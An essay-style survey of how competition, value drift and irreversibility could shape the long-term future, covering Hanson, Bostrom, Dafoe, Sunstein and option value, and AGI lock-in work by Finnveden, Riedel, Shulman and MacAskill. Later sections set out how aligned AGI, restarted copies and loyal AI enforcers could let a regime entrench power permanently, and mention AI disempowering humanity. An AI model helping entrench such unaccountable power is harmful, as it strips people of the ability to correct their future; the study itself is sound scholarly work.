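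Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would ignore projects that are slow to yield a return, such as collecting most of a star's light. Those who fell behind would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations, if they kept their ancestors' preferences. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. A wave of colonists might have passed this way long ago and left little behind.

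The result depends on many generations, since selection needs time to work. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas probes that travel long distances directly would go through few generations and might behave quite differently. Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders of each region and leave the interior fairly untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see.

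Hanson's model also leaves out coordination. Hanson (2003) claimed that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe, and that the preferences that remain will be those that produce the most offspring. Hanson (2008) again made the outcome depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era, a point on which he and Bostrom largely agree.

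### Values as a cost of competing

Competition can erode values even when the people who hold them stay in place. A company in a race to build AI may skip safety tests because testing takes time. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, generalises this to any human value that makes a competitor less effective, and calls the process *value erosion*. He suggests privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples. He thinks that in the long run, competition could lead to the spread of countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values.

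This begins differently from Bostrom's scenarios. The manager who gives up her customers' privacy may still value it, and so may the customers, even though they now have less of it. But if managers who refuse to make that sacrifice go out of business, selection may eventually leave in charge people who never cared about privacy.

A model in Dafoe (2022) illustrates how much competitors might knowingly sacrifice. Two sides bid up the level of risk until one gives way. Under the usual assumptions, each side bids on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. Suppose a leader thinks that winning the AI race would be as much better than the present as the present is better than nuclear war. That leader should be willing to accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Rational competitors in the model stop well short of certain disaster, but Dafoe warns that real leaders may be overconfident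 or care about winning for its own sake.

Competition erodes a value only where keeping it costs more than it earns. Many parents pay extra for a safer car, and buyers can compare crash test results, so manufacturers compete to make safer cars. Privacy is more vulnerable because few customers know what a company does with their data, so a firm that protects it may get no reward.

### Too much selection, or too little?

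Hanson's more recent worry seems to be the opposite of Bostrom's. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and other essays, he argues that there used to be many small cultures, and that war, famine or disease tended to eliminate those whose norms served them badly. Peace and wealth now allow almost any culture to survive. The small cultures have merged into a few enormous ones, whose norms change faster than they used to. He expects harmful changes to accumulate because there is little selection to remove them. His main example is fertility, which in most rich countries has fallen too low to maintain the population without immigration.

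Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that selection no longer corrects. Value drift as defined earlier also includes changes that selection causes, such as the rise of the fast-growing group.

Bostrom and Hanson also judge the results by different standards. Bostrom asks whether the activities that make life worth living will survive, while Hanson mainly asks whether a culture's norms help it survive. A change can meet only one of these standards. Assadi reports that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, yet farming spread because it supported more people. Smaller families may be a failure by Hanson's standard, but many parents wanted them and are glad to have them.

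There is some reason to think selection among cultures has weakened. Assadi observes that many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and that they survive the economic cost. He adds that technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. But selection also happens without conquest or famine, as when workers move to richer countries or governments copy successful rivals. These pressures probably still eliminate bad economic policies. They do much less to correct low fertility, because a rich country with few children continues to attract both migrants and imitators. Hanson's claim is therefore more convincing for family life than for trade or technology. A thorough test would compare how quickly harmful norms disappeared in different centuries, but so few large cultures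 remain that there is little to compare.

Weak selection may still determine which values prevail, only slowly. Hanson suggests that small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, could replace today's mainstream culture. A group with 1% of the population that grew two percentage points a year faster than the rest would equal the rest in size in about 230 years. If that happened, mainstream values would be lost to selection, as Bostrom feared, because mainstream culture had first drifted into having too few children.

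Bostrom's scenarios need much stronger competition than exists now, which could come most obviously from minds that can copy themselves. People take decades to raise a new generation, but a program can copy itself in minutes. If the fast-growing group's advantage were half a percentage point a *day*, it would reach parity in 920 days. So there may be too little selection among human cultures today and far too much among digital minds later. A government that responded to Hanson's worry by encouraging cultures to compete harder would do nothing to prepare for Bostrom's scenarios.

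### A future that almost no one would have chosen

Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over it. The losers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

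He describes two ways such a future could last. Technology might stop advancing, so that the practices that were most competitive at that point would remain so indefinitely. Or competition might change what people and machines want. If they later gained the power to choose their future, they would use it to pursue the values competition had given them, and the chance to act on the earlier values would be gone.

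Assadi thinks any one of three conditions could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong agreements among independent powers could do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability must be at least

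$$P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W \text{ or } C)$$

where *W* is a world government, *C* is strong coordination and *D* is a strong defensive advantage. Someone who puts these three probabilities at 50%, 60% and 70% should think there is at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first.

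Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. Dismissing it requires less confidence at each step than this suggests, because an 80% chance of success at each would reduce the combined probability of failure to 0.8%. But 80% is hard to justify at the second step. If the great powers had failed to form a world government, the same distrust would probably make other strong agreements difficult.

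The product is also only a minimum. A world government might fail to use its power, or break up after a million years, a small part of the time the Earth can support life. To choose its future, humanity would also need to know the long-run effects of its choices, which Assadi thinks is very much open to doubt.

He is also cautious about trying to prevent an evolutionary future. If competition leaves decision-makers with little control over history, anyone who wants to stop the competition will have little control too. Creating a world government, Bostrom's remedy, would increase the risk of a global tyranny. Assadi also mentions Hanson's concern, a form of the "too little selection" worry, that a government without rivals might slowly decay, much as old firms and legal systems do.

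### Agreements without a world government

Independent parties sometimes restrain themselves. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They limited the number of licences and enforced the rules themselves. Governments also agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

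The fishers could see who was in the wrong place, but countries that agreed not to build certain kinds of mind would find it much harder to check on one another. One proposal is for rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust the code. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct but was secretly rigged. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

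### Who can afford to keep their values?

A civilisation that stayed rich could perhaps keep its values indefinitely, just as rich people spend money on opera and old churches without going bankrupt. But Assadi argues that today's wealth may not last. If there is a limit to how much people can produce from fixed resources, and the population keeps growing, income per person could eventually fall back to subsistence.

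Even while wealth keeps growing, whether values survive competition depends on how their cost grows. Suppose two investors each earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of her income on things she values, so her wealth grows by 4.5% a year. If investors like her owned 99% of the wealth at the start and investors like the first owned the rest, her group's share would fall to half after about 920 years.

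Now suppose she spends a *fixed* half unit a year, which is a tenth of her first year's income and a smaller share each year after that. In the long run she still has about 90% as much as the investor who spends nothing. People who want a certain number of parks and concerts can therefore keep their values at a modest cost, provided they own enough to invest. But anyone who wants to turn a constant share of all new wealth into happy lives will keep falling further behind those who don't.

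Patient people could avoid even that loss by competing as hard as anyone else until there was nothing left to compete for, and only then using what they had won for the things they cared about. Hanson's selection at the frontier wouldn't remove such colonists, because they would behave just like the others while they were there. Their seeds would have to carry instructions for what to do later, but these might add almost nothing to the weight. If the instructions slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. The race would have an end, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel.

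Patient agents might still have to share the universe with others. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) rejects the assumption that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Sharing would matter less to someone who also rejects it, because having half the stars would be much better than having none.

But the plan works only if the colonists can defend what they have taken and their values survive the wait. Digital minds might preserve their values by comparing copies of their original goals and correcting any errors. Humans have no such method, and a family that spent ten generations focused only on getting rich, in order to support the arts at the end, would probably produce several generations with no interest in the arts.

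## When a change can be reversed

Suppose a family gets rich over ten generations, planning to spend the money on the arts, but loses interest in them along the way. It could still pay for an opera house, but it won't. Its loss is irreversible if the word means that nobody will go back, but not if it means that nobody can.

A common-sense definition covers both cases. A change is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would require more than anyone will be able or willing to give. The family's loss counts as irreversible only because the definition includes "willing", a word that causes problems later.

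Even this definition needs a limit on what counts as a change. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. A government can tear up a motorway, but it can't change the fact that the motorway was there. Environmentalists who call a harm irreversible usually mean a large change that restoration could undo only at enormous cost, if at all. Cost is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between the reversible and the irreversible. The change also has to be for the worse, which is why people take no special precautions against losing a wisdom tooth, even though that loss is irreversible.

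Sunstein thinks the word "irreversible" is best reserved for two concerns. One is the loss of flexibility when people commit themselves before they know enough. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people value differently from money. They will pay only so much to save it, but no sum can replace it. Some attempts at restoration therefore fall short. If engineers replaced a wild river with an artificial one that carried the same water, someone who loved the original for its history would say it was gone.

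Whether the new river restores the old one depends on what people valued about it. The same is true of a language that enthusiasts rebuild from recordings after its last native speaker has died. At least in such cases, calling a change "irreversible" is partly a value judgment. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each only describes or also evaluates.

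### Four obstacles to going back

The obstacle may be *physical*. When the last dodo died, no amount of money or goodwill could bring the species back.

The obstacle may be *strategic*, meaning that someone would prevent the return. A well-armed dictator may be able to stop people from restoring the old constitution even if they want to and know exactly how. Competitors can also prevent a return without intending to, if a firm that brought back its human managers would lose its customers to rivals. Strategic obstacles depend on who holds power, so they can disappear quickly when a ruler dies or rivals reach an agreement.

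*Practical* obstacles arise when people lose the skills or institutions they would need. If a country let machines decide all its court cases, it would eventually have no experienced judges and nobody to train new ones. It could probably rebuild the profession from books, but slowly and with great effort.

Finally, the obstacle may be *motivational*, meaning that nobody wants to go back, sometimes even when people regret the change. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about a law that makes American officials study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Breyer worried that a late study would change nothing, partly because of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". This reluctance can be rational. Officials should not start a dam that costs 100 to build and brings benefits worth 60. But once they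 have spent 90, finishing it costs only 10 more and still brings 60, so they should finish it even if they regret starting it.

In other cases people have no regrets, because they no longer care about what they gave up. The rich family is like this.

A motivational obstacle to reversing a change tends to become a practical one, because people who don't want to go back have no reason to keep up the skills they would need. Different obstacles also need different precautions. A seed bank may keep a physical way back open and a treaty may restrain a dictator, but neither helps a family that has lost interest in music.

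### The point of no return

The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a loss. It may come long before anyone can see the loss. A species has passed it when only males are left, though the survivors may live for years.

When the obstacles are practical, the deadline for reversing a change depends on how long people take to respond. Suppose the last judges who could train successors will retire in year 30. Training takes ten years, and parliament needs five years to agree on it, so the debate has to begin by year 15. If people first notice in year 20 that the machines' verdicts are getting worse, they are too late, even though experienced judges still sit in the courts.

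The race to colonise space that worries Bostrom might become irreversible as soon as it begins, so he suggested that the only feasible way to avoid such a "whimper" may be to prevent the race from starting. This is convincing for a race in which each colony launches the next, because nobody at home can call the colonists back. It is less convincing for slow losses that depend on people's continued cooperation. For example, if each generation has to vote again to keep machines running its courts, it gets another chance to stop.

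People can also declare the point of no return too early. The October 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic way back remains. A failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that no way back remains, and neither does a low estimated chance of recovery. Someone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why the ways back would stay closed.

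That is a demanding standard, because small chances add up. If an oppressed population has a 0.1% chance of freeing itself each year, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and a 99% chance within five thousand. A thousand years of oppression would be dreadful even if it eventually ended. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) makes a similar point about civilisations stuck at a low level of technology. The longer they are stuck, the more likely it is that something ends the stagnation, though that could be extinction rather than recovery.

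The October 2026 analysis also shows why the share of disasters that people recover from is a poor measure of a policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and half of all catastrophes would be permanent. A new policy cuts the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 5% to 1% and the chance of a permanent one from 5% to 4%. People would be safer because both kinds are less likely, even though they would recover from only a fifth of the remaining catastrophes instead of half.

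The analysis leaves unclear whether people have a "realistic" means of restoring their influence if they could restore it but never would.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In the 1970s, economists began to work out how much irreversibility should count against a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should choose between preserving land and developing it permanently. In Sunstein's account, the land is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. If they keep it, they can still sell the timber should they learn that hardly anyone visits, but once they cut it down, they can't bring it back if they learn that people would have treasured it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the government should count this loss of choice against logging. Henry (1974),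 in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached a similar result that year.

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if people are uncertain about the consequences, cannot undo the commitment, and will learn something in the meantime.

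A simple case shows how much each of these matters. Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to a society and a 40% chance of being worth −100. If the society waits a year, it will find out which, but it will lose 10 by waiting.

| Choice | If the technology is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | +100 | −100 | 20 |
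| Wait, then adopt only if it is good | +90 | −10 | 50 |
| Adopt now, and undo a bad result for a total loss of 10 | +100 | −10 | 56 |
| Adopt now, but people refuse to undo a bad result half the time | +100 | −55 on average | 38 |

When adoption is irreversible, waiting is better by 30 and would remain better as long as the loss from delay stayed below 40. When people can undo a bad result with little loss, they do better to adopt at once, since they get the benefits without the loss from delay. But if adoption itself makes them unwilling to go back half the time, their average loss from a bad result rises to 55, and waiting is again better.

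If *L* is the average loss when the technology turns out badly, adopting now is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4L = 60 - 0.4L$$

This is better than waiting only if *L* is below 25. The formula treats all four obstacles alike, because *L* is the same whether people are unable or unwilling to undo the damage. In this example, waiting is the better choice if the chance that people would be unwilling is more than one in six. A society should therefore be especially careful with a technology that changes what its users want, even if they could stop using it at any time.

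The −100 has to come from a standard people hold before they adopt the technology. Afterwards they might score the same result differently.

### When waiting is also irreversible

Delay can also do permanent damage. If the technology is a vaccine, people it could have saved will die during the year of waiting. Sunstein prefers to speak of "irreversibilities" because both going ahead and waiting often have irreversible effects.

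Sunstein's main example is climate policy. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions now is like buying an option, because it would let people stop or slow the warming later at a lower cost. But if the danger turns out to be small, the money companies spent on cleaner power stations can't be recovered either. Fisher himself later wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether uncertainty and irreversibility favour spending sooner or later. Sunstein concludes that the likely losses from warming justify the losses from greater investment in cutting emissions. He bases this on the size and likelihood of the losses, since the irreversibility of one side would not have settled the question.

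He adds that the delay may harm people other than those it benefits. Genetically engineered crops might do irreversible ecological harm, but the benefits of genetic engineering would probably go mostly to poor countries. If rich countries hold up such crops to keep their own options open, they may harm the people least able to bear the loss.

Another argument for delay is that future generations will almost certainly be richer and know more, so they may be better able to deal with problems when they arise. This argument is strong for problems they will recognise, such as floods, but weaker when the problem is that they have stopped caring about something, because more knowledge and money won't help them solve a problem they don't think they have.

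### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty that affects almost any attempt to guide a new technology. Early on, people can easily change its course, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When there were only a few cars, a city could easily have kept them out, but hardly anyone could have foreseen the smog and the suburbs. Once people understood these effects, millions lived miles from work and needed to drive there.

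The case for waiting assumes that the society will learn more even if it doesn't act, and the dilemma casts doubt on this. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher were thinking of information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But many effects of a technology become visible only once people use it. If that is true in the worked case, the society loses 10 by waiting a year, learns nothing, and then faces the same gamble. Waiting would be worth 10, less than the 20 it would get by adopting at once.

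A trial may be better than either. Suppose a tenth of the country adopts the technology irreversibly and the rest waits a year. A bad result now loses 10 instead of 100. If the other nine-tenths lose 9 by waiting, the trial is worth 60 − 4 − 9 = 47. But a trial can miss effects that appear only when everyone has adopted the technology. For example, a town that tries machine judges can still borrow human ones from the next town if something goes wrong, but it couldn't if every town had replaced its human judges.

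Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring technologies that people can still change after they have spread. This is sensible, though the most flexible design is often not the cheapest or the best.

His dilemma assumes that people will eventually recognise the harm and regret that it is so hard to undo. A technology that changes their values might take away that regret. They could then know all its effects and see nothing to correct.

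### The contented dystopia

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* is the standard example. Its rulers grow babies in bottles, teach them in their sleep to love their place in society, and give them a drug called soma when they feel unhappy. Bostrom mentions the book as an example of a world order so stable that it could keep humanity from developing further. People on a reservation still marry and bring up their own children, and one of the rulers keeps a Bible and other forbidden books in his safe. So a return to the old way of life is still physically possible, but hardly anyone outside the reservation wants it.

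The novel is a mixed case, because the rulers also exile people who become too independent. Ord's *desired dystopia*, which most of the inhabitants want, needs no such rulers. In his example, a world never recognises some serious injustice, even though its citizens might have free elections, honest historians and full power to end it next week.

Reversibility does not distinguish a contented dystopia from a contented good society, whether "reversible" means that people can go back or that they will. If it means that they can, the dystopia is reversible and the October 2026 test would not count its people as disempowered, even though the injustice might continue for as long as the dystopia lasts. If it means that they will, the dystopia is irreversible, but so is every improvement that people are glad of. Almost nobody in a modern democracy wants to bring back serfdom, and nobody thinks this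 makes its abolition a disaster.

It is more useful to ask whether the inhabitants could find out they were wrong and act on it. In Huxley's world they mostly couldn't. The rulers ban books that would make the case for another way of life, and people trained from infancy to dislike solitude probably wouldn't finish them. In the unjust but free society, a critic can publish an argument and persuade a few people, and perhaps eventually a majority. Opponents of slavery started in much the same way. This society can correct its mistake, although it may never do so.

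Bostrom (2013) imagines that a completely reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants. Everyone might agree on a wish that seemed best at the time and still get a dismal future. A right to change the wish later might protect them, provided they could still tell that something was wrong. Bostrom therefore sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. The citizens of Huxley's world have largely lost the ability to recognise what is valuable, while a population under a hated dictator has lost the ability to steer towards it.

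He also says that humanity's values should not be "corrupted" on the way to greater power. To apply that condition, people need a standard other than reversibility for telling corruption from improvement, such as what they would approve of if they were fully informed and had thought carefully.

### Good changes that are meant to last

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, after a campaign to end the disease permanently. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus, so someone could bring the disease back. Hardly anyone thinks the world is better for having that option, except perhaps for vaccine research, and governments work hard to keep anyone from using it.

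A reversible change can also be terrible. Bostrom's examples of endurable disasters include a stifling religious era that covers the whole world but eventually ends. Its end would be little comfort to people who spent their entire lives under it.

Reversibility measures whether people can correct a change that turns out to be a mistake, not how good the change is. Being able to correct a change matters most when people are unsure whether it is good, and hardly at all when they have excellent reasons to think it is, as with the eradication of smallpox.

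The ability to reverse a change also has a drawback, because people may abandon good changes by mistake. Suppose that in the worked case, when reversing loses little value, people wrongly abandon a good technology one time in ten and get nothing from it. The value of adopting it falls from 56 to 50. Making adoption permanent would prevent this mistake, but people would also be stuck with the bad results, and the value would fall to 20. The ability to reverse is therefore worth keeping in this example, though it would not be if the technology were almost certain to be good.

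Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up flexibility *precommitment value*. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them sing. Constitutions work similarly. A rule against torture does the most good when a frightened government wants to repeal it.

However, such rules protect whatever the people who wrote them happened to believe. The American constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. In 1865, Americans abolished slavery by amending the same constitution, which made abolition hard to reverse too.

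## Lock-in and path dependence

The American ban on slavery may not still be in force in a thousand years, because governments fall and later generations reinterpret old laws. Some writers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these sources of change, so that the people who hold power when it arrives could set rules that last for millions of years.

### Path dependence without lock-in

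An outcome is *path-dependent* if it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. George Stephenson built early English railways with the rails four feet eight and a half inches apart, and later builders copied him so that trains could run from one line onto the next. If he had chosen a slightly different width, that one would probably have spread instead. The economist Brian Arthur studied how small accidents can determine which technology prevails. Douglass North applied the idea to institutions, which may be so hard to change that they survive even though they work badly.

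Some path-dependent outcomes can be reversed. In 1886, railway companies in the American South moved the rails on thousands of miles of track to match the northern lines, and did most of the work in two days.

An irreversible loss need not lock in the rest of the future. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, nobody can bring the language back, but her grandchildren may still live under any kind of government and hold any values.

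*Lock-in*, the very long-lasting stability of some feature of the world, is harder to define precisely. Ord describes it as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) avoids this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. For example, if a ruler designs her successors to love her laws, the successors could repeal them but never will.

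Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. An important feature of the future becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. These chances are roughly those that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a historian doesn't lock anything in merely by learning something new.

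Extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. Many independent groups leaving for space in different directions would also count, if they could never again agree on common rules. Read literally, the definition would even cover the lost language, since its absence is now certain, which is one reason to restrict the definition to features that matter for humanity's long-term future. The three also admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash ruler who fixes her first ideas in place from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already considered the arguments.

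### How a goal could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution.

The institution would have to remember its goals. Written laws become unclear once the people who wrote them have died and can't explain what they meant. Founders could instead discuss their goals at length with an AI system and store the whole system, so that later officials could ask it about cases the founders never imagined. Storing several copies makes copying errors easy to control. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time,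 and a vote among five about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

To lock in its goals, a dominant institution would also have to stay loyal to them. AGI could replace the soldiers and clerks who might disobey, but only if its makers had solved the alignment problem. Finnveden and his co-authors think solving an easier version would be enough. The systems wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban unaligned rivals.

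Even a loyal system might change as it learned about the world. The institution could catch this by restarting a copy of the original whenever a hard case arose. It could also restart several copies, explain the facts to each in a different order, and check whether they agreed.

Finally, the institution would have to survive accidents and enemies. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, as the paper assumes, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there were people, and watch anyone who might build a rival army. Natural disasters are a smaller worry. The paper cites Ord's estimate that the chance of a natural existential catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one expected every million years. But AI systems that ran on nuclear power could survive an asteroid strike that threw up enough dust to block the sun for years.

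The three researchers find the arguments about memory and survival solid but are less sure about loyalty, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if humanity meets no aliens.

Another possible drawback of stability on this scale is that an institution could preserve confused values by stopping anyone from thinking them through. Suppose the founders decreed that every person has one vote, and people later learn to copy themselves. Restarted copies of the original AI might disagree about whether a man with a thousand duplicates has a thousand votes, depending on which arguments they heard first. A cautious institution could then settle for a tolerable answer and keep its systems away from the arguments that led to the disagreement. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even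 technological progress.

### MacAskill's mechanisms

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He prefers "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because there is no sharp line between a locked-in feature and one that is very likely to last. He looks for events that could easily not have happened, whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and which change how good one should expect the future to be.

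A dominant government could align an AGI with its constitution and give the AGI control of the police and military robots. The government could then periodically reload the original AGI to check that later versions were still loyal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries might enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to trust them.

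Death has so far ended every ruler's day-to-day influence. But a digital mind wouldn't age, and medicine might stop ageing in people too. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. This might have been less stable than it sounds. Copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each might want *its own* happiness, as Finnveden et al. point out, and conflict seems especially likely among copies of Stalin.

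Rulers could also design the next generation. If they could choose what their subjects wanted, they wouldn't need spies or prison camps, because nobody would want to rebel. Well-meaning people might do lasting damage in the same way. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works like this, parents who made sure their children shared their morals would end it.

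Individuals might fix their own values as well. With enough control over their minds, religious zealots could make themselves unable to doubt. Ordinary people might feel pressure to do something similar to prove they would never sympathise with a view their neighbours abhorred. Some of these changes would be self-perpetuating, because someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting it, has no reason to change back.

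A worldwide concentration of power would remove the outsiders who have upset most political arrangements in the past. Even an absolute dictator might later give up power or reconsider his views, but he would never have to listen to an opponent. MacAskill thinks that people who seize such power are more likely than most to be cruel. A civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would also face no new technologies that could upset its political order.

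Space settlement could have a similar effect without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners might keep it for as long as they liked. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The choice of rule might come soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small, very fast craft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

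### Ten years at a time

A regime could become permanent without having all this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years. In that time they develop the means to secure it for another twenty, and during those twenty for another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone was able to make a regime permanent.

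Doubling the length of each period isn't quite enough to make the leaders' rule permanent. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in every period, however long it is. After ten periods, or 10,230 years, they have about a 35% chance of still being in power. If the chance of losing power also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of ruling forever. Small yearly chances of liberation add up to near certainty only if they don't shrink this quickly.

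MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have started such a process. Their constitution has preserved recognisably liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States reached superintelligence first and used AGI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future. But they didn't expect this, and for most of that period a lost war or a second constitutional convention could have ended the process.

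### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

*Variance* measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is then

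$$100^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2500$$

Now suppose that the events of this century will move the chance of the good outcome either up to 79% or down to 21%. In both cases the remaining variance is

$$100^2 \times 0.79 \times 0.21 \approx 1660$$

which is about a third less. A century that had this effect would not decide the future, but it would change the odds a great deal.

His first reason is the high probability of AGI this century. He also expects an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a decisive one. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. Governments facing new weapons and ideologies would have strong reasons to adopt emergency measures such as mass surveillance, and leaders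 who expected to live indefinitely would have selfish reasons to keep them.

People have tried to lock in their values before. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

These reasons support the direction of the estimate better than its size, which is a personal judgment. The Cathars are also a mixed example, because the church destroyed a rival but didn't keep its own monopoly. The Reformation began less than three centuries after the crusade ended. Few of history's many attempts at entrenchment have lasted, so the estimate depends heavily on whether AGI would make the next attempt different.

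### Sceptics about persistence

Sceptics object that the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out" as later events swamp them. Hitler's Reich, for example, lasted twelve years rather than the thousand he planned. Many who take this view make an exception for extinction, because it can't be reversed.

MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it appears. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as 50%, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If the replacements were just as good, preventing human extinction would have only a quarter of the long-run value it seemed to have. A sceptic who thinks it has more value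 has to predict that human civilisation would be better than the alternatives, but sceptics say nobody can make that kind of long-range prediction.

This is a good reply to people who make an exception for extinction, but it doesn't show that anything else will last. For that, MacAskill relies on an analogy with a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past upheaval is compatible with future stability. But a roulette wheel is designed so that the ball settles, and it is unclear whether history has any similar tendency.

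Evidence is mixed on how much rulers' deaths contribute to political change. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Bryan Caplan's view that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, which suggests that immortal rulers would have made a large difference. But it also reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, because coups and wars would have removed most of them anyway. Longer lives would therefore do little to keep a dictator in power unless machines also replaced the officers who might overthrow him.

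A reader of the Forethought summary raised another doubt, about competition between immortal institutions with conflicting values. They might fight until one wiped out another, and some might create successors with new values, so natural selection would continue on a longer timescale. MacAskill's argument does need either a single dominant power or defences strong enough to stop the fighting. Finnveden and colleagues add that selection would be much weaker if AI systems with different final goals were equally good at growing and fighting.

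A sceptic could also accept that some present acts will have permanent effects but doubt that anyone can direct those effects. A treaty on star systems might influence the next billion years, but if nobody can tell whether the influence will be good or bad, its permanence is no reason to sign. This objection seems strongest against complicated schemes and weakest against preventing a global tyranny, since nearly everyone expects such a tyranny to be bad.

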